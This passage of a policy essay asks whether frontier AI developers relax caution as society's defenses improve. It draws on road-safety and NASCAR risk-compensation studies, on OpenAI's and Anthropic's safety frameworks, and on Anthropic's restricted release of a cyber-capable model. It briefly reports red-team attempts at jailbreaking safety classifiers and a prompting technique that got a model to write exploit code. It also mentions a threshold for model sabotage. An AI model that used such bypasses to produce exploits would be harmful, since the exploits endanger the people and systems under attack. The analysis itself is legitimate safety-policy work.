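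The game differs from an AI company's situation in several ways. The players were online volunteers with an average age of 28, playing for a few pounds, and none were recruited as executives. More importantly, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A player could escape it by losing, whereas a company that loses an AI race can still suffer from the winner's accident. Players also saw their exact personal risk in every round, while a developer never gets such clear information about the world's defenses. It's somewhat surprising that people with such good information barely reacted to a move from 60 to 90 percent. I expect a company would react even less to a vague improvement in other people's safety, although a company with billions at stake also thinks harder than a volunteer playing a twenty-minute game.

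### Ordinary drivers

In 1966 the United States began to require safety features in new cars, including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and dual braking systems. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had offset nearly all of this benefit by driving less carefully. In his data, the features saved the lives of some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents.

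Critics quickly attacked the method. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that other researchers had found large reductions in occupants' deaths, while Peltzman relied on trends in published fatality data. Peltzman now largely agrees about the quality of the work. In an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" that an undergraduate should redo, but maintains that some offsetting response is real and that the current dispute is over its size.

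Pedestrians and cyclists provide a better test because seat belts can't protect them. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should be killed as belt use rises. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) applied this test to all fifty American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, counting motorcyclists among the people outside cars. Belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths outside them. Cohen and Einav also explained why some earlier researchers had found compensation. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which makes belts look harmful unless the analysis corrects for it.

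*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among car occupants, and again there was no clear change in deaths among people outside cars. Drivers may take years to adjust to a safer car, but Anderson and colleagues found no increase in those deaths even four or more years after a law took effect. However, when they gave more populous states more weight, three of four versions of the analysis linked the switch to stricter enforcement with more deaths outside cars.

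Drivers must respond to danger to some extent, even if a study finds no effect. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* repeats the well-known thought experiment that people would obviously drive more carefully if governments banned seat belts and carmakers fitted steering wheels with spikes pointing at the driver's chest. Something a little like this happened in 1967, when Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. Car insurance claims fell by 40 percent for six weeks and then returned to normal, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). The change was presumably frightening at first, and people soon got used to it.

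The economists Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that most road-safety research can't settle whether drivers respond to safety equipment by taking more risks. Police reports cover only people who crashed, so they omit careful drivers who avoided an accident. Cautious people also choose safer cars and wear belts more often, which makes the equipment look more effective than it is. Maheshri and Winston consider state-level studies more credible, though useful for fewer questions. They also cite their own 2006 work with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. They object that driving simulations remove the physical and financial danger, and with it the trade-off that researchers want to study. The same objection applies to the simulated AI race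 for £2.

### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing avoids some of these problems. In NASCAR, the main American series, the cars are similar, safety equipment is compulsory and records are good. Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that researchers could watch the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer.

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that drivers compensate for safer cars. They estimated, as quoted by Building Speed, that making the cars 10 percent safer leads to about 2 percent more reckless driving. If accidents also rise by 2 percent and each is 10 percent less likely to injure someone, injuries still fall by about 8 percent. According to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), Andrew Maness later studied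 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and estimated that the same safety improvement increases reckless driving by up to 3.8 percent.

The extra risk can fall on other people. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, used a major NASCAR safety rule as a natural experiment and found more accidents on the track afterwards and greater danger to spectators and pit crews. The most extreme estimate comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* found that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars improved.

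Racing drivers probably compensate more for safety equipment than commuters do. Commuters, like airline pilots, gain very little from recklessness, and traffic and speed limits would constrain them first. Professional drivers also know what equipment they have and see many more crashes than ordinary motorists do.

But the contrast may arise partly because compensation is easier to detect on a racetrack. Cohen and Einav estimate that a strictly enforced belt law raises belt use by about 22 percentage points, and laboratory studies suggest that a belt prevents 40 to 50 percent of deaths in a crash. The law therefore makes the average front-seat occupant roughly 10 percent safer. If motorists responded as strongly as NASCAR drivers, they would drive about 2 percent more recklessly. Around 5,000 people outside cars died each year in Cohen and Einav's data, or about 100 per state, so a 2 percent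 increase would mean two more deaths a year in a typical state, which would be very hard to detect. The belt studies are good evidence against the nearly complete offset that Peltzman reported, but much weaker evidence against a modest one.

### Which driver a frontier developer resembles

A frontier developer's incentives look more like the racing driver's. It has rivals, a small lead can be valuable, and it employs people whose job is to understand the risks. The comparison holds only if caution limits the developer's speed, rather than something else such as a shortage of chips.

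Safety equipment in a race car also protects the driver, who controls the speed, while patched hospital software mostly protects people who have no say in a model's release. The closest equivalent in racing would be a stronger fence in front of the grandstand, but these studies measured responses to safer cars and equipment. Pope and Tollison's result gives some reason to expect a weaker response to a fence. Drivers who felt safer exposed crews and spectators to more danger, which suggests that they gave bystanders' safety little weight and so would have little reason to speed up when bystanders were better protected. A developer that cares more about outsiders would have more caution to relax when their protection improves.

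The evidence from car racing applies more directly to defenses against harms that would also reach the developer, such as a pandemic or a successful attack on its own systems. If a developer responded to those defenses as NASCAR drivers responded to safer cars in Sobel and Nesbit's estimate, society would keep about four-fifths of the protection it had paid for. With a response like the one in Formula One, society would keep none of that protection.

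## What developers' written safety policies allow to affect the pace

If a frontier developer had a rule linking its pace to society's defenses, the rule would most naturally appear in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities require which protections. Outsiders can compare a written rule with what the company does, and the rule affects which reasons executives can give openly, though it doesn't reveal what they think.

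Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies are good ones to check because both companies held models back in 2026. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August until it had the right safeguards, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). In November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The policies of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers may differ from these.

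### How a capability leads to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it sets two levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, that trigger extra requirements. A model at the "High" level makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, where severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying such a model. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.

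Suppose a new OpenAI model does very well on hacking tests. Staff send the results to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or propose stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice.

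The group bases its judgment on the model's capability, the threats it could create, OpenAI's safeguards, and the "baseline risk from other deployments". That baseline covers other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. Society's defenses aren't on the list, though they could affect how serious the threats look.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model meets the first if it could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones. It meets the third if it has enough access to sensitive systems that its own sabotage might lead to a global catastrophe, and the fourth if it could automate the work of top research teams. Cyberattacks have no separate threshold, so a decision to withhold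 a model that is good at hacking need not be based on this policy.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of setting a fixed list of controls for each future threshold. In the report, it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and then share it with the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

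The table shows what each current policy allows to affect a decision.

| Policy | Model's capabilities | Developer's safeguards | Rivals' conduct | Society's defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Yes: four "capability thresholds" | Yes: a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", in some situations | Yes: one commitment to delay ends if Anthropic loses its "significant lead" | Only in advice to the industry: a "credible governance regime" can lower the security needed |
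| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, April 15, 2025 | Yes: "High" and "Critical" | Yes: they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Yes: OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" | No rule, but "few available societal safeguards" helps explain one threshold |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Yes: "risk tiers" | Yes: the "sufficiency of implemented safeguards" | No rule, though "market analyses" inform the assessment | No rule, but they could change the estimated "scale and probability of harm" |

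### Where society's defenses could enter

None of these policies has a rule that allows a faster release when outside defenses improve, but several parts of them could still let such defenses affect the pace.

Society's defenses can affect which dangers a developer tracks. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework. One criterion is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. For example, if governments developed a cheap treatment for a crop disease that spreads slowly, the disease would no longer meet that criterion, and OpenAI could stop treating the ability to create it as a reason for special safeguards.

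The nearest real case involves nuclear weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a less demanding category, for dangers that need more research. It cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, and legal controls on information and equipment. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* repeated this reasoning a year later. Controls on fissile material are one of society's defenses, although governments built them long before modern AI. But OpenAI's stated conclusion was that nobody could fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and it didn't claim that the controls made a faster release safe.

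OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, partly because many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It didn't claim that society was ready to provide them. Fortune (2025) described a shift from mandatory testing for disinformation to voluntary consideration. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion often needs a response from society but didn't think this excused OpenAI. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI prefers to handle it mostly by monitoring models after release.

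Stronger defenses could also raise a threshold. In OpenAI's cybersecurity category, a model reaches the High level if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and Critical involves breaking into many "hardened real-world critical systems". If hospitals and banks become much harder to attack, a model that would have crossed a threshold in 2025 might fall short of it in 2028. But OpenAI's routine tests use proxies with preset pass marks, which wouldn't automatically reflect a national patching campaign.

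The biology thresholds are less flexible. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares a model's help with novel weapons to what people could do with only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed dates stop a dangerous capability from looking ordinary just because other companies now sell it, but they don't determine whether a new vaccine should be considered in the assessment.

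Threat modeling, which means identifying how a model might lead to harm, leaves more room for judgment. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that misuse of a model for weapons would mostly involve large numbers of users, who were more likely to get past the safeguards with a trick prompt than through theft by an employee. A judgment that DNA suppliers now catch most dangerous orders could likewise lead a developer to relax a requirement.

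Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, though the framework gives no figure for that level. The harms include an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A patching program could reduce the risk to an acceptable level even if OpenAI hadn't changed its own safeguards. OpenAI must also record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding. If a release depended on outside defenses, this record would be a good place to note it.

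The most explicit link between outside protections and what a developer must do for itself appears in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Under these, developers of the most dangerous models would protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the strongest attackers who aren't subject to a credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats" to each other's weights, so if governments built a good one, each company could spend less on guarding against the others. This link applies only to security, and Anthropic presents the recommendations as goals it can't promise to meet alone.

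Both companies also treat weak defenses as something to improve. OpenAI describes its Critical biological threshold as a danger with "few available societal safeguards". If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards of its own, and must contribute to pandemic preparedness. Anthropic plans to identify worrying routes to novel weapons and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them. Neither company promises to speed up once these preparations are complete.

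### What OpenAI may do if a rival is reckless

The treatment of rivals is much more explicit. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company announced in April 2025 that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The framework itself limits this to systems at the High or Critical level, and OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It can then lower its own safeguards for that type of capability only if it

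- judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what is already available. Suppose a rival's unprotected model helps criminals carry out 100 serious attacks a year, and OpenAI has an equally capable model with strong safeguards. If OpenAI loosens those safeguards, most of the criminals who switch to its model would have used the rival's anyway, so the total might rise from 100 to 102. If the rival's model didn't exist, loosening the safeguards might have caused 40 attacks.

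Better defenses can reduce marginal risk too. If patching stopped half of all attacks, loosening the safeguards without the rival's model in the world would cause 20 attacks instead of 40. But the clause lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards only if a rival has behaved badly first, so better defenses alone would not be enough.

The clause is nearly the reverse of risk compensation, because it lets OpenAI become less careful after the world has become more dangerous. A defense could even keep OpenAI's requirements in place. If chip controls prevented a reckless company from training its model, OpenAI would have no grounds to use the clause.

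Society's defenses can't trigger the clause, but once a rival has released its model, patching could have the awkward effect of helping OpenAI justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI has to show that weakening them wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, which is easier when hospitals and banks are well protected. In the example, patching would cut the extra attacks from 2 to 1.

Fortune reported criticism of the clause within a day of the framework's date. The clause seems to have remained in effect. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no equivalent, but when OpenAI (2026) introduced that document in May, it wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI was still using the *Preparedness Framework* in September, when it designated Astra as Critical.

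The newer framework makes the clause less useful to OpenAI. A model it covers must still have an acceptable level of residual risk, whatever a rival has done, though OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The newer framework's definition of serious harm also starts at a far lower level. The clause may change soon, since OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework* and was working in September on a framework for safety documentation during training.

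### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic made a bigger change. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

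In version 3.0 of its safety policy (February 24, 2026), Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

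Anthropic still commits to delaying its models in two situations. Both involve models it calls "highly capable," meaning they cross its threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

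If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs.

Suppose Anthropic and a careless rival are equally advanced. Anthropic isn't in the lead, and its competitors don't all have strong protections, so neither commitment applies. Anthropic also commits to try to match any competitor's better protection that it could adopt at similar cost, but this doesn't necessarily involve a delay. The policy therefore leaves Anthropic most free to continue in the situation where competition is most likely to lead to carelessness.

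Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and the current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. But the change did remove an obligation to pause. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had good reason to call the move from unconditional to conditional commitments "massive", because employees and the public can hold a company to an obligation much more easily than to an option.

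Anthropic's policy also covers marginal risk in general. If Anthropic believes AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and partly justifies continuing by pointing to the risks other systems would pose anyway, it must explain how this comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, a decision normally made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic can still use the comparison, but these rules make it harder to do so quietly.

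If chip controls held back every serious competitor, Anthropic would have a clear lead and would be committed to slowing down until it could show that its models were safe. The defense would then make Anthropic more cautious, which is the opposite of what the risk-compensation worry would predict. Controls on exports to China can't have this effect alone, because Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and other American companies.

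### What the wording can't settle

A policy with no rule about society's defenses may still let a developer give them considerable weight. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" because it is unclear what level of assurance would be enough. A member of the Safety Advisory Group who believes that banks are well protected might accept a weaker misuse classifier than a colleague who doesn't, and both could follow the policy without mentioning banks. Anthropic's Risk Reports must include any other consideration "material to our risk analysis", which is broad enough to cover vaccines or patched software.

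Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them (Amodei, 2026). His focus on protections within the company may suggest that the state of hospital software doesn't play a large part in his decisions, but a sentence in an essay arguing for legislation is weak evidence about how Anthropic decides on releases.

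A consideration doesn't necessarily matter just because a policy mentions it. OpenAI's phrase about "few available societal safeguards" explains why a novel biological threat would be so dangerous, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would raise the threshold if there were more safeguards, or that anyone has ever proposed doing so. Similarly, the rival clause shows that OpenAI wanted to keep an option open, which it could leave unused for years.

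Even an explicit instruction can leave the pace uncertain. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI suspected in August that Astra had reached this level, it paused many activities but continued some training and evaluation that met stricter security requirements. This may well have complied with the policy, since OpenAI had been defining new requirements and hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. But a reader going only by the word "halt" would probably have predicted a more complete stop.

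Companies can also rewrite their safety policies, so a threshold constrains a company only as long as the company keeps it. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In the July version, it clarified that the threshold for automated AI research doesn't apply when overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools are making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Changes like this can be sensible corrections.

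The influence of rivals is also easier to detect than the influence of society's defenses. If OpenAI formally lowers its safeguards because of a rival, it has to announce the change. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it has to explain this in a Risk Report, though it can redact parts of the public version. Neither company has a similar duty to announce that it accepted more risk because it expected hospitals or vaccine makers to limit the damage. Readers of the public record could therefore overestimate the influence of rivals relative to that of defenses. Some of the influence of rivals is hidden too, because OpenAI's advisory group can consider their models in its ordinary assessment without a public statement.

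The written policies therefore provide much stronger evidence that rivals can affect a developer's requirements than that society's defenses can. They allow some response to better defenses, mainly through estimates of threats and residual risk, but they don't commit either company to releasing faster when defenses improve.

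## Cyber defenses and the decision to withhold or release a model

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model was too good at breaking into software to release to the public. It instead gave the model to organizations that defend software, and nine weeks later released a closely related model to everyone. This is the clearest case for testing whether a developer responds to society's defenses, because patching software reduces the harm that worried Anthropic. The company also published its reasons at each step and figures on patching progress.

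### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, compared Claude Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning.

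On April 7 Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), warned that without safeguards people could use such models to exploit the many existing flaws in the world's most important software.

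Carlini and colleagues wrote that access started with defenders so they could begin securing the most important systems "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available". From the first day, then, a head start for defenders was a stated reason for restricting access. But it explains giving defenders the model better than it explains making the public wait, because the head start was largely over models that other companies would soon build. Defenders would have needed it even if Anthropic had never planned a public release.

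Anthropic said that it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped that users would eventually be able to deploy models of the same class at scale. For that, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a less risky Opus model. The announcement set no condition tied to patching, such as a target for the number of flaws fixed or the share of critical software scanned, and no minimum length for the head start. Its only deadline, 90 days, was for a public report on what the program had learned.

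Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the restriction didn't stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic used its own judgment, so outsiders had no agreed test for when the restriction should end. The restriction applied only to release. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version widely since February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems, and by June the company had a successor ready.

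Weak defenses were still part of the case for withholding the model. A model that excels at finding software flaws is dangerous because there are so many to find, and Anthropic would have had much less reason to hold back if there were almost none. The April decision therefore supports two of the conditions that risk compensation requires. Caution was slowing a frontier developer's release, and it concerned a harm that outsiders can reduce.

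### What Anthropic knew about the patching

By May 22, Anthropic and its launch partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic first gave that figure in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report with the same main title as the April announcement. Anthropic wrote that finding flaws no longer limited progress, but people couldn't check, report and patch them as fast as they were found.

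The report gives detailed numbers for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects.

| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source software, May 22 |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate of what it had found | 6,202 |
| Checked so far, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
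| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only about one in seven of the 530 reported flaws had a known patch, and Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws that it hadn't yet reported. (The 530 include some that maintainers had asked to see unchecked.) Anthropic said that many maintainers were still within the customary 90 days between the report of a flaw and its publication, and that some had probably issued patches without announcing them. But it also conceded that open-source maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

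Companies that fixed their own code seem to have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been patched, so the overall share of flaws patched may have been higher than the share in open-source code.

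On June 2, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 additional organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company repeated that patching was the bottleneck and said it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

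In both updates, Anthropic gave missing safeguards, rather than the backlog of patches, as the reason for keeping such models from the public. In May it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse, and that this was why it had "yet to release Mythos-class models to the public." In June it wrote that it still needed safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop".

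On June 8, the day before the public launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain (Schneier, 2026, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

### The launch of Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one new model. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The existing Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards.

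The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and outputs. If a user asks Fable 5 to find a way into a company's network, a classifier flags the request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Even so, the classifiers activated in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

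Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said the company had hoped to release such capabilities once it had strong enough safeguards, and that these safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". As evidence, it cited more than 1,000 hours of outside attempts to break the classifiers, which had produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, gave the same reason for the timing in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), saying the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

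The launch post mentions that Glasswing had helped defenders secure critical software, as an example of the good that such models can do. Anthropic didn't argue that this work made Fable 5 safer to release.

Oddly, Anthropic described the necessary safeguards as undeveloped on June 2 but as good enough on June 9. The work must have been far along by June 2. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in the month before launch it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. The June 2 wording may have been out of date, or the company may not have wanted to reveal a launch it was still deciding on. Patching is a poor explanation for the change, because maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a single serious flaw.

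### Did patching affect the release date?

Anthropic says that weak defenses contributed to the delay and better safeguards ended it. This account has at least been consistent. In April the company said safeguards would make a release possible, in May it said it was waiting because they weren't ready, and in June it said it was launching because they were complete. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* also reported that Anthropic had made wider access depend on safeguards from the start. This makes the explanation more credible than one that first appeared on launch day. If it is right, faster patching wouldn't have led Anthropic to release Fable 5 any earlier.

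In June, Anthropic could also have taken patching into account without saying so. The makers of the most widely used browsers and operating systems had by then worked with Mythos Preview for nine weeks, and an executive might reasonably have concluded that the worst gaps were closing. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time" to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals. This describes a benefit of the restriction, but it was written ten weeks after the restriction had ended for the public version and doesn't show that anyone asked in June whether the window had been long enough.

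Nobody seems to have waited for the patches to be finished before launching Fable 5. It launched 63 days after the Glasswing announcement of April 7, so even a maintainer who received a report that day still had almost four weeks left of the customary 90 days to fix the flaw. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported open-source flaws by May 22. Even at five times their pace since the announcement, they would have fixed only about 150 more by launch day, leaving more than half unpatched.

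Patching also matters less to a release when a developer's own safeguards work. Suppose an unprotected model would lead to 100 serious cyberattacks a year, and a national patching campaign would halve this to 50. With classifiers that stop 95 percent of the attacks, the same campaign would cut attacks from 5 to 2.5. The campaign is still worthwhile, but it prevents 2.5 attacks instead of 50, so the company has much less reason to schedule a launch around it. Anthropic withheld mainly cyber capabilities in April, and in June it still withheld most of them from the public.

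Commercial reasons could explain both dates. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build interest in it, though he thought the caution was justified (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Mythos Preview was also expensive, at $25 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, respectively. The drop fits the idea that Anthropic couldn't afford to serve the earlier model to millions of people, but the first price may have been what large security teams would pay. In the launch post, Anthropic cited limited capacity only as a reason to introduce Fable 5 to subscribers in stages.

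Anthropic also faced pressure to launch. Nolan noted that it had confidentially filed for a share offering just over a week earlier. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports an argument that this model matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests without causing a catastrophe. If that argument is sound, Anthropic lost customers with each month of restriction, and the restriction kept less capability from attackers than it seemed to.

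Commercial pressure and safeguards can both explain when a model is released, because a company decides how quickly to build its safeguards. Anthropic doubled the staff on the problem. It also chose to block too much at first instead of spending longer on precise classifiers, so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* later estimated that waiting for more precision in those safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Most likely, safeguards determined when Anthropic was willing to release Fable 5, and commercial pressure affected how hard it worked to get there and how many harmless requests it was prepared to block. Patching may have played a large unstated role in June, but there is little evidence for this.

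The explanations differ in what they predict if circumstances had been different.

| If this had been different | Defenses affected only the delay | Defenses affected the release too | Commercial and capacity reasons decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software was far harder to attack in April | Mythos Preview reaches the public sooner | Mythos Preview reaches the public sooner | No change |
| Maintainers patched twice as fast in May | No change | Fable 5 launches earlier, or with looser cyber limits | No change |
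| Anthropic had much more computing capacity in April | No change | No change | A public release comes sooner |

Internal documents could resolve much of the uncertainty about whether Anthropic was responding to society's defenses or to commercial pressures in spring 2026. If the papers its leaders read before approving Fable 5 gave patching rates and assessed whether they were high enough, defenses probably influenced the decision. Evidence that the company set a launch date before the safeguards passed their tests would favor the commercial explanation, as would messages from April about a shortage of chips.

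Outsiders can also watch how a company changes its classifiers after launch. Fable 5's cyber limits remained after its launch, and a company tracking society's defenses would be expected to relax them for ordinary users as software became harder to attack. So far, Anthropic has instead relaxed them based on who the user is and what the product lets them do. In August it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product that returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. The product gives no direct access to the model, because someone who receives only a patch can't steer the model toward an attack. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, depending on their work and whether they qualify. For ordinary users of a later model, Anthropic still sends many cybersecurity questions to weaker models, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

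### The government's order of June 12

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

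Reporters who saw Lutnick's letter described its reasons differently. According to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. According to the Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter gave no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary and only referred to laws about technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. These accounts are compatible if that legal language was the letter's only explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that, in calls with the company that day, officials also insisted that the Amazon technique unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

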